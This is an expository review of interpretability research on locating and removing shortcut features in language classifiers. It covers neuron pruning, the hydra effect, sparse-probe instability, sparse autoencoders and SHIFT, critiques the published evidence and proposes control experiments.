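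The best mask raised accuracy on HANS by 6.7 points. Pruning with the ordinary loss accounts for 2.2 of those points, and MacU lacks this useful control. The best mask also lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points on entailment pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, so an edit that weakens one shortcut can make the classifier more vulnerable to another. The hypothesis-only mask slightly raised accuracy on those pairs but did no better on HANS than ordinary pruning. For paraphrases and fact verification, masks changed accuracy on the challenge sets by less than a point.

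When Sae Lim and colleagues reran the method, the masks reached 66.79% on HANS and 83.71% on MNLI. Both scores were nearly 3 points higher than those from zeroing the 700 neurons they had located, so learning what to prune worked better, at least on this task.

The masks removed the largest share of weights from BERT's early layers and from attention, whereas Sae Lim and colleagues found the strongest effects of overlap in the last two layers. Meissner and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be encoded early. Their other, simpler explanation is that pruning the last layers harms accuracy more directly, so training tends to keep those weights. The masks may therefore show which weights can be removed with little loss of accuracy rather than where the shortcut is encoded.

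### Pruning the most influential neurons

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, suspect that some of the neurons behind a model's most confident answers encode patterns that help on one dataset but fail on others. They use integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to the model's top answer, averaged over ten examples, and then prune the highest-scoring neurons in a single layer. To choose the layer and the share of neurons to remove, they try every layer with shares from 5% to 40% and keep the combination with the best accuracy on the same ten examples.

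For a model with 32 layers, that means comparing 256 edits on ten examples, which can produce only 11 different accuracies. The selected edits still improved accuracy. On SST-2, unpruned LLaMA-2-7B got eight of the ten examples right. Pruning layer 10 raised that to ten and reduced the error rate on the test set from 11.13% to 6.46%. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose from 75.19% to 82.35%. Repeating this with five random draws of ten examples gave an average of 82.93% with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so the gain doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples.

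Pruning random neurons barely changed accuracy. This supports the scoring method only if the random neurons got the same search over layers and shares of neurons pruned, and Ali and colleagues don't specify whether they did. As they say, the scoring step needs no labels, but choosing the layer by accuracy does need them.

The gains are also weak evidence about shortcuts. The ten examples and the test questions come from the same dataset, and none of the test sets isolates a shortcut cue, as HANS does. Pruning might have corrected a general preference for "yes" or "positive", much as zeroing made Sae Lim and colleagues' classifier predict "entailment" less often. Ali and colleagues found that scoring neurons on questions the model had answered correctly worked better than scoring them on its mistakes (85.25% against 79.81% on BoolQ). They take this as a sign that confident correct answers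 reveal spurious patterns. But the pruned neurons had then been helping to produce right answers, so calling them detrimental is debatable.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Many researchers edit the neurons they have located and, if the model's behaviour changes as expected, take this as confirmation that they found the right ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, can reproduce. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris" until the model no longer answered correctly. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited one layer at a time to make the model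 give a false answer, and measured how well each edit worked.

Locating a fact by restoring activations did not show which layer to edit. The correlation between the effect of restoring a layer's activations and the success of editing that layer was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the individual fact raised this only to 94.8%.

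Those two figures overstate the case. The edit's success rate was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for location to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a shortcut. The layer explained less of the variation in those tests, 58.5% on average, but location still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

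Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information stored in another. If so, locating the information shows where the model stores it, and editing tests the separate question of where a change is effective. They studied facts and whole layers, so the result may not apply to single neurons in a classifier.

An experiment in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) is more worrying for MacU. Wang and Veitch used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the place where it represents truthfulness. Adding a simple, precomputed vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. But when they optimized the edit for each set of heads, the random heads often worked just as well, and both sets came close to fine-tuning across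 all the heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads they chose at random.

A powerful search can evidently find a good edit in many places. MacU also optimizes its edit, using a swarm search, so its gains in accuracy are weak evidence that the proximity score found the right neurons. MacU lacks a control that runs the same search on the same number of random neurons from the same layers. If accuracy rose by a similar amount in that control, MacU could still be useful for improving a classifier, but we would learn little from it about where the shortcut is.

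The right location may still matter for how long an edit lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained made-up personal details into chosen weights of two language models, so they knew where the information was. They applied existing methods for making a model forget, and measured how well the size and direction of the changes picked out the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method that was best at making the models forget scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the right weights to change scored 0.915.

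Both methods largely stopped the smaller model from giving out email addresses. After further training on other personal data, however, more of the forgotten addresses came back with the imprecise method. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, the two methods were about equally resistant. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that how robust an edit is depends strongly on how researchers choose the components to change.

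Researchers could run the same test on shortcut edits by fine-tuning the edited classifier briefly on ordinary data and measuring how quickly its accuracy on HANS falls back. A slow decline would suggest that the edit had removed the shortcut and not just hidden it. The fine-tuning data would have to be free of the shortcut, though, or the classifier might learn it again.

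## Checking whether the located neurons really carry the cue

An edit can succeed at neurons that never carried the shortcut, so a claim about where the shortcut lies needs tests of its own. Sun and colleagues ran two on MacU's neurons. In one, they zeroed or amplified the located shortcut neurons and measured the classifier's average proximity to the shortcut list:

| Shortcut neurons | SNLI | SST-2 |
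|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Zeroed | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Amplified | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Zeroing the neurons lowered the proximity on both datasets, but this was almost guaranteed, because MacU selects neurons by how the proximity changes as they go from zero to their actual values. Amplifying them is a more independent test because it takes them beyond that range. In the figures Sun and colleagues report, amplifying raised the proximity by 0.02 on SST-2 but lowered it by 0.03 on SNLI, although they write that it raised the proximity.

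The unchanged values also don't match the 0.98 and 0.91 in their comparison of MacU with other methods. They normalised both sets of figures, and the mismatch is harmless if they used a different normalisation for each. But if the figures come from different texts or training runs, the measure can move by 0.10 for reasons unrelated to the neurons, which is more than zeroing moved it on SST-2.

Unlike Sae Lim and colleagues, they also report no control with random neurons. Zeroing any few hundred neurons in the same layers might lower the proximity too.

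The other test compares how active the two groups of neurons are on four film reviews:

| Review | Correct label | Prediction | Causal-cue neurons | Shortcut neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" | Negative | Positive | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| A complaint about an illiterate script | Negative | Positive | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| A film that "can not be said to suck" | Positive | Negative | 0.062 | 0.086 |
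| "good film, but very glum" | Positive | Negative | 0.103 | 0.155 |

In four misclassified reviews, the shortcut neurons are 1.4 to 1.9 times as active as the causal-cue neurons, and Sun and colleagues conclude that shortcuts drove the errors. But there are no correctly classified reviews for comparison. The shortcut neurons may be more active on every text, for instance because activations are higher in the layers where most of them lie.

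The last two reviews fit the explanation badly in any case. The words "suck" and "glum" probably misled the classifier, but they are real signs of a negative opinion. If they are on the causal list for "negative", the label the classifier predicted, MacU counts attention to them as use of causal evidence, and the causal-cue neurons should have been the more active group.

### A neuron that responds to different things in different data

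Researchers often decide what a neuron responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how this can mislead, using coordinates of the final CLS vector in BERT without fine-tuning as the neurons. A neuron's top texts in one dataset often share an obvious theme, so the neuron seems to encode a single concept, but the theme changes in another dataset. Neuron 221, for example, shows different patterns in questions from Quora, in Wikipedia and in books. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Weighted combinations of neurons have the same problem.

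The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the fact that an ordinary dataset covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. If film reviews occupy one region of the vector space and restaurant reviews another, the film reviews that lie furthest along some direction may have nothing in common with the restaurant reviews that lie furthest along it.

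Collecting a located neuron's top texts again from other datasets can show whether it also responds to useful evidence. Ideally, these datasets include every kind of text that the edited classifier will handle. For example, a neuron whose top SST-2 texts all mention famous directors looks like a good candidate for zeroing. But on restaurant reviews, where directors never come up, the same neuron might respond to complaints about slow service, and zeroing it would remove that evidence.

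After fine-tuning, when many neurons in the last layer encode the label, a neuron there could show the same theme, such as praise, in every dataset. That consistency would be evidence only that the neuron follows the label.

### Later layers that compensate

Zeroing can also make an important neuron look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of how much each layer matters in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and tracked the score of its top answer.

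- **The direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to that score, leaving aside anything later layers do with it.
- **The total effect** is how far the score falls when the layer's output is replaced. They used the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than the direct effect, and the two had little correlation except in the late layers. The total effect should have been at least as large, because replacing the output removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

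The reason is that later layers compensated. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues knocked out the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. They named this the hydra effect. Feed-forward layers near the output also compensated. They normally lower the top answer's score, but they lowered it less when the attention layer was missing.

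Suppose a shortcut neuron adds 2.0 to the score for "contradiction". When a researcher zeroes it, one later layer adds 1.2 more than usual and another subtracts 0.5 less. The score falls by only 0.3, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the neuron hardly matters. The researcher could catch this mistake by also measuring the neuron's direct contribution, by recording the later layers' outputs before and after the edit, or by holding those outputs at their original values while zeroing the neuron.

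This model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups. BERT was trained with dropout, so it may well have backups too. However, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Removing one neuron out of 3,072 is a much smaller disturbance, and later layers may not react to it at all. The risk is greater for edits that zero hundreds of neurons at once.

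### An arbitrary choice among similar neurons

When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a search may return only one of them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five checks for this and related problems, and tests them on an earlier claim that a handful of feed-forward neurons reveal when a language model is making up an answer.

The researchers asked two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and a medical version called MedGemma, to answer each question ten times. They kept the questions with ten right answers or none, and trained a probe that took 348,160 activations as input to distinguish the two groups. A penalty drove most of the probe's weights to zero, and the researchers called the two to ten neurons with nonzero weights "hallucination neurons".

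The penalty explains why the choice can be arbitrary. It charges for the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty). If two neurons are interchangeable and the probe needs a total weight of 1, then

one neuron with weight 1: |1| + |0| = 1

both neurons with weight 0.5: |0.5| + |0.5| = 1

A penalty on absolute weights (L1) is the same whether one neuron has a weight of 1 or two neurons have 0.5 each. If the two neurons are nearly identical, chance variation in the sample can therefore give all the weight to either one. A penalty on squared weights (L2) is 1 in the first case and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both.

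The five checks are:

1. **Correlation.** Does each selected neuron correlate strongly with one that the probe left out?
2. **Resampling.** Does the search find the same neurons when repeated on random resamples of the data? The measure is the number of neurons found both times, divided by the number found at least once.
3. **Change of penalty.** Does a probe with the L2 penalty rank the same neurons highest?
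4. **Random control.** Does zeroing the neurons do more than zeroing random neurons from the same layers?
5. **Transfer.** Does the search find the same neurons with other datasets and models?

On Gemma, the first three gave these results:

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
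| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

For sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means that two runs shared six or seven, so the selections are far from random but not unique. The overlap across question sets was also partial. The general and biomedical searches shared four neurons, when chance would produce almost none, but no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The probes transferred better than the neuron lists. A probe trained on the web searches did well on the biomedical questions, although the neurons selected for those two sets did not overlap.

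The random control supports the hallucination neurons less well than Cavus and colleagues conclude. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. On BioASQ, zeroing the selected neurons lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a change twice as large. The significance test compared the edited model with the unedited one, not with the random control, so it can't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

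Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models. As with MacU's amplified neurons on SNLI, the two opposite interventions changed the result in the same direction, as one would expect if any change from normal activations does a little damage.

MacU does not use a sparse probe, so its choice of neurons need not be arbitrary in this way. But it does apply a cut-off, which would separate two near-identical neurons if one scored just above it and the other just below. Rerunning the search on resampled texts would show how often that happens, and zeroing neurons that closely resemble the located ones would show whether they matter just as much. Cavus and colleagues suggest a control like the zeroing test but leave it for future work.

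### A stable ranking of the wrong neurons

Finding the same neurons on every run is only limited evidence that they are the right ones, because a method can make the same error each time. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of ranking the rows of a language model's weight matrices by importance. Each row produces one output value of an attention or feed-forward component, and zeroing the row silences that value.

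To test a ranking, they zeroed the rows at the bottom, then separately the rows at the top, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. A good ranking should do little harm at the bottom and a lot at the top. To measure stability, they computed each ranking from 8 text samples and again from 128, and correlated the two. These are results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30% of rows zeroed:

| Ranking by | Stability (1 is perfect) | Perplexity, bottom rows zeroed | Perplexity, top rows zeroed |
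|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |

Relevance propagation assigns credit for the output backwards through the network, layer by layer. The most stable ranking was the worst at identifying rows the model doesn't need, and the least stable ranking had the largest gap between its top and bottom rows. A search that fails a resampling check has a problem, but passing the check is not evidence that the neurons matter.

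As a control in this experiment, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as each method would have. With integrated gradients' layer counts, perplexity was 1,301, compared with 98 when the method chose the rows, so its choice of rows within each layer mattered. With relevance propagation's layer counts, random rows gave a perplexity of 459, which is better than the 830 from the method's own choice. At the bottom of the ranking, relevance propagation evidently did better than average activation because it favoured the right layers, not the right rows. Most of MacU's neurons are in layers 8 to 12, so random neurons from all over BERT would be the wrong comparison for them.

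Zeroing nearly a third of a network also puts it into states that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Eswar and colleagues reply that this disruption is the same whether the top or bottom rows are zeroed, so it cancels in the comparison. That is only partly convincing, because zeroing rows with large outputs disturbs the network more than zeroing rows with small ones. The random rankings support their case better, since they produced no such gap between top and bottom.

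This test measures how important a neuron is for predicting text in general, so a neuron could rank near the top and have nothing to do with negation or any other cue.

### Topics that travel with the cue

A neuron may appear to carry a cue because it responds to something that accompanies the cue. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for toxic language. Political conversations turn toxic more often than most, so a search for the source of toxicity may instead find the parts of a model that respond to politics.

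Suppose that 100 film reviews contain the word "unflinching", 80 of them about war films and 20 about comedies, and that another 100 lack the word, 20 about war films and 80 about comedies. A neuron has an activation of 0.9 on reviews of war films and 0.1 on reviews of comedies, whatever the wording. Its average activation is then 0.74 on reviews with the word and 0.26 on reviews without it, so it appears to detect "unflinching".

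The remedy is to weight each review by

weight = p(word status) / p(word status | topic),

where the word status is whether the review contains "unflinching". A war-film review with the word gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a comedy review with the word gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 80 war films and 20 comedies now each have a total weight of 50. The same happens among the reviews without the word, both averages become 0.5, and the apparent link disappears.

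Fotouhi and colleagues use a more elaborate version of these weights to estimate indirect effects in two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They had the models complete prompts from a toxicity dataset, labelled the completions with GPT-4, and automatically clustered the prompts into three topics. Without the correction, some feed-forward layers seemed much more responsible for toxic output than others. The correction reduced these differences, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localized.

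Fotouhi and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and the evidence is limited. They used only three topics, with similar toxicity rates (6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz), so there was little confounding by topic to remove. The weights are also hard to estimate for such high-dimensional data, and errors in them could change the pattern across layers. The researchers did not zero any layers to check the result. They also studied whole layers, so it is unclear how much the correction would matter for single neurons.

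For a shortcut cue, matched pairs that differ only in the cue usually work better, because they also keep the topic the same. Weights are still useful for cues that are hard to edit, such as word overlap.

### Interventions that work through an unused route

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted change and still give a false picture of how the network works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how this happens when a researcher trains the intervention. They looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that would let them control a model's output by swapping in values from another text.

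In one experiment on sentiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "The X was Y and Z", where X was a kind of food or entertainment and Y and Z were both positive or both negative adjectives. They then trained an intervention to make the topic decide the sentiment, so that swapping in the value from a sentence about breakfast would push the model towards "negative" on a positive sentence about a concert. The intervention worked on words they had not used in training, making the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label on average.

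The model presumably doesn't judge concerts by whether they are food. The intervention exploits two separate facts: one direction in the network distinguishes the topics, and another moves the predicted sentiment. In a simplified case with two numbers,

topic = +1 for entertainment, −1 for food

sentiment = +2 for a positive sentence, −2 for a negative one.

The trained intervention takes the difference in topic between the two sentences (here −1 − 1 = −2), doubles it, and adds the result to the sentiment. The sentiment becomes 2 − 4 = −2 and the prediction flips, even though only the intervention links topic to sentiment.

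One way to expose such a feature is to remove it and see whether normal behaviour suffers. In an addition task, Sutter and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent carrying a one, because changing it changed the tens digit as expected. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model barely relies on the feature, but not proof, because they note that the hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate for what was removed, could hide a larger role.

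The other check is to search for a feature that makes no sense. The same method could use the carry to shift the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. When a method finds senseless features this easily, finding a sensible one is little evidence that the model uses it.

Copying one neuron's activation from another text, as Sae Lim et al. and Vig et al. did in related ways, is much less prone to this problem. The change can act only through that neuron's outgoing weights, so it has no effect if later layers don't use the neuron. MacU's swarm search is more prone to the problem because it chooses new values for many neurons at once.

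### Tests with a known answer

All these checks look for signs of error without knowing the right answer. Planting a shortcut in the training data at least settles which cue the classifier uses, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had earlier turned this idea into a test of attribution methods. They invented tokens that do not occur in ordinary text and planted three kinds of shortcut:

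- **Single token:** one of two made-up tokens gives away the label.
- **Token in context:** the token gives away the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives away the label.

For each shortcut, they copied some of the training examples, inserted the shortcut's tokens, set the label to match, and added the copies to the original data, making the dataset 20% larger. They trained one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data, then tested both on examples in which only the planted tokens predict the label. BERT trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate, while BERT trained on the original data was at chance, 50%. So the first classifier must be using the planted tokens, and a good attribution method should give those tokens the highest scores.

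These are some of the results for BERT. For a shortcut of n tokens, each figure is the share of the n top-scoring tokens that were planted.

| Scoring method | SST-2, single token | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
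| Integrated gradients from the mask token | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The simplest method did best, and integrated gradients with its usual baseline did worst. But the ranking depends on the network. On an LSTM, an older type of network, integrated gradients with a zero baseline found the single token in SST-2 every time, while the length of the gradient vector found only about half of the ordered-pair tokens. Bastings and colleagues trained one model for each condition, so small differences mean little.

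The result does not directly apply to neurons, because Bastings and colleagues scored input tokens. The failure of the zero baseline may even be specific to input tokens. Integrated gradients from zero gave the same figures as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, probably because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the first layer. Shrinking the vector towards zero therefore barely changes what the network receives. A feed-forward neuron's activation is not rescaled on its own in this way, so shrinking it has a real effect.

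No equivalent test exists for ordinary neurons because nobody knows which neurons a trained classifier uses for a cue. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* calls labeling them impractical and proposes voting instead, so that neurons found by several methods count for more. But methods can share a mistake. In Eswar and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-3.1-8B, three simple rankings based on weights and activations agreed with one another about attention rows slightly more than the gradient and relevance methods did, but they were much worse at finding rows the model could do without.

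The two classifiers of Bastings and colleagues could still provide a partial test. A researcher would locate shortcut neurons in the classifier that uses the planted token, zero them, and repeat the two accuracy measurements. If the search worked, accuracy on the planted examples should drop from nearly 100% towards 50%, and accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences should stay near 93%. This would confirm that the located neurons matter for a cue the classifier certainly uses, though not that the search found all of them. It would also be an easy case, because a made-up token has no meaning from BERT's pretraining, whereas "not" has a meaning that the classifier needs.

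### A two-by-two test

For a cue like "not", the claim to test is that one group of neurons serves the shortcut and another serves the real evidence. That calls for zeroing each group and measuring two things each time. With negation in entailment data, the two measures could be:

- **Shortcut reliance:** the average fall in the probability of "contradiction" after edits like UNMASK's, which remove the negation word but keep the correct label.
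- **Causal accuracy:** the share of sensitivity tests, such as adding or removing a negation so that the correct label changes, in which the classifier gets both versions right.

Judging an edit requires both shortcut reliance and causal accuracy. A broken classifier that always predicts "neutral" has zero shortcut reliance, which looks like a perfect edit, but its causal accuracy is also zero. Overall accuracy can't replace the two measures because it mixes them.

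The test also needs random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer as the shortcut group. One random group could be unusual, so drawing many is better. If zeroing the shortcut neurons lowers reliance on the cue more than zeroing any of 19 random groups does, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

The following invented results would support separate groups:

| Neurons zeroed | Shortcut reliance (points) | Causal accuracy (%) |
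|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70 |
| Shortcut neurons | 6 | 68 |
| Causal-cue neurons | 18 | 45 |
| Random neurons (average) | 19 | 69 |

Compared with zeroing random neurons, zeroing the shortcut neurons lowers reliance by 13 points and causal accuracy by 1 point. Zeroing the causal-cue neurons lowers reliance by 1 point and causal accuracy by 24 points, so each group mainly affects the measure it should.

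These results, also invented, would not support separation:

| Neurons zeroed | Shortcut reliance (points) | Causal accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 70 |
| Shortcut neurons | 7 | 49 |
| Causal-cue neurons | 9 | 46 |
| Random neurons (average) | 19 | 69 |

Both groups matter, because zeroing random neurons has almost no effect. But zeroing either group weakens the shortcut and the use of real evidence by similar amounts. Perhaps both searches found neurons that detect "not", which the classifier needs for the shortcut and for real evidence. A researcher who zeroed only the shortcut neurons and measured only reliance would see a drop from 20 to 7, almost the same as in the first table, and might conclude that the search had isolated the shortcut.

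If the two searches find some of the same neurons, as MacU's do, the shared neurons should form a third group with its own row. Otherwise they would lower both measures whichever group they were in, and could hide a real separation among the rest. The test is also worth repeating with each neuron set to its value on a matched text without the cue, in case zeroing itself causes some of the damage.

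Sun and colleagues already have both groups of neurons for SST-2 and SNLI. They also have rewritten reviews and sentence pairs, which they could use to measure the causal accuracy. They would still need to zero the causal-cue neurons and some random groups of neurons, and to measure reliance by how predictions change instead of by proximity.

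## Using learned features and directions instead of neurons

If zeroing the shortcut neurons also makes the classifier worse at using real evidence, the search may have picked the wrong neurons, or single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. Text has far more properties than a layer has neurons, and most of them are absent from any one sentence. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) motivates this line of work with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, which would explain why one neuron can respond to different things in different datasets.

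An invented example with two neurons shows how this affects editing. "Spielberg" changes their activations by (0.8, 0.6) and "brilliant" by (−0.6, 0.8). The positive score is 0.2 times the first activation plus 1.4 times the second, so each word raises it by 1.

| Edit | Effect of "Spielberg" | Effect of "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 1 zeroed | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Neuron 2 zeroed | 0.16 | −0.12 |
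| "Spielberg" direction removed | 0 | 1.00 |

Zeroing either neuron fails to separate the two words, but subtracting the component along (0.8, 0.6) separates them exactly, because the two directions are at right angles. A network with more concepts than neurons can't have all its concept directions at right angles, so removing one will usually disturb others a little.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions without labels. It has the same form as one of BERT's feed-forward layers, but it learns to reproduce its own input. For an activation vector x and m features,

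f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = f_1 v_1 + … + f_m v_m + c

where x̂ is the reconstruction, w_i determines when feature i is active, and v_i is its direction. There are more features than coordinates in x, often many times more. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 + … + f_m).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. The directions v_i usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term by lengthening every v_i and shrinking every f_i. Some versions drop the second term and allow a fixed number of active features per token.

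To remove a feature, a researcher subtracts f_i v_i from x and leaves everything else in place. What remains includes the part of x that the autoencoder did not reconstruct, which was 1% to 15% of the variance in the study below, so any trace of a shortcut in that part survives the edit.

### SHIFT: features against neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared features and neurons directly. From Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, they built a training set containing only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts the label perfectly in this set, so a classifier can fit the labels by learning either gender or profession. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

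Their classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their editing procedure, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much zeroing each feature would change the probability of the correct label, using integrated gradients on the biased training data. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, for example because a feature promoted words associated with women.
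3. Zero the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance or collect examples where it fails. For comparison, they use the balanced labels to choose the 55 features or 55 neurons with the strongest effect on predicting gender. A neuron here is any single coordinate of the vectors inside the model. These are the results on the balanced test set, in per cent. Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

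| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, features chosen by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

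Average accuracy on the people who break the pattern, male nurses and female professors, rises from 24.5% to 52.3% when the neurons are removed and to 84.5% with SHIFT. Because the four groups are equally large, this average equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 percentage points. Removing neurons worked less well even though Marks and colleagues had used the balanced labels to help choose them. They also tried to choose neurons by reading the texts that activated them most, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

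This is good evidence that features are easier to judge than neurons, and that removing 55 features separates gender from profession better than removing 55 neurons. It doesn't rule out that some set of neurons could separate them as well, because 55 may have been too few. In a separate experiment on grammar, fewer than 100 features and autoencoder error terms explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues also edited the two slightly differently, setting the neurons to their average values and the features to zero.

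The setting also favours features in a way that may not carry over to a fine-tuned BERT. Pythia-70M stays frozen and only the linear layer on top learns the shortcut, so the model's representations of gender and profession don't change. Fine-tuning does change representations. Chew and colleagues found that it moved "Spielberg" next to "exquisite", so an autoencoder might no longer find separate directions for the shortcut and causal cues.

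### Was gender an easy case?

A follow-up on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, traced most of the gain to features of single words. Removing only the ten features found right after the model's word-embedding step gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the result of removing all the features. Removing only the other features gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier gave 93.7% profession accuracy, so an autoencoder is hardly necessary when the shortcut consists of a dozen known words. Word overlap would be a harder test because it isn't tied to particular words.

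The procedure also looks different on larger models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran it on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 2 and 9 billion parameters:

| Model and procedure | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 |
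| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT and retraining | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT and retraining | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |

Removing the features brought gender accuracy close to chance but raised profession accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, because the old linear layer had relied so heavily on gender that it made poor use of the remaining information. Retraining that layer on the same biased data produced most of the improvement. This suggests that the removed features carried much of the gender information, since a classifier that could still easily detect gender would presumably have learned the shortcut again.

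### An automated version of the test

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of SHIFT that needs no human judge, called spurious correlation removal. It trains one linear classifier on biased data and another to predict the spurious label, such as gender. It then zeroes the features that contribute most to the gender classifier, and measures the biased classifier's profession accuracy on balanced data. The score is

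score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − biased accuracy),

so 1 means that the edit recovers everything the shortcut cost, and 0 means that it recovers nothing. There is no retraining after the removal, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes. On the Gemma results above, that rule would hide most of the benefit.

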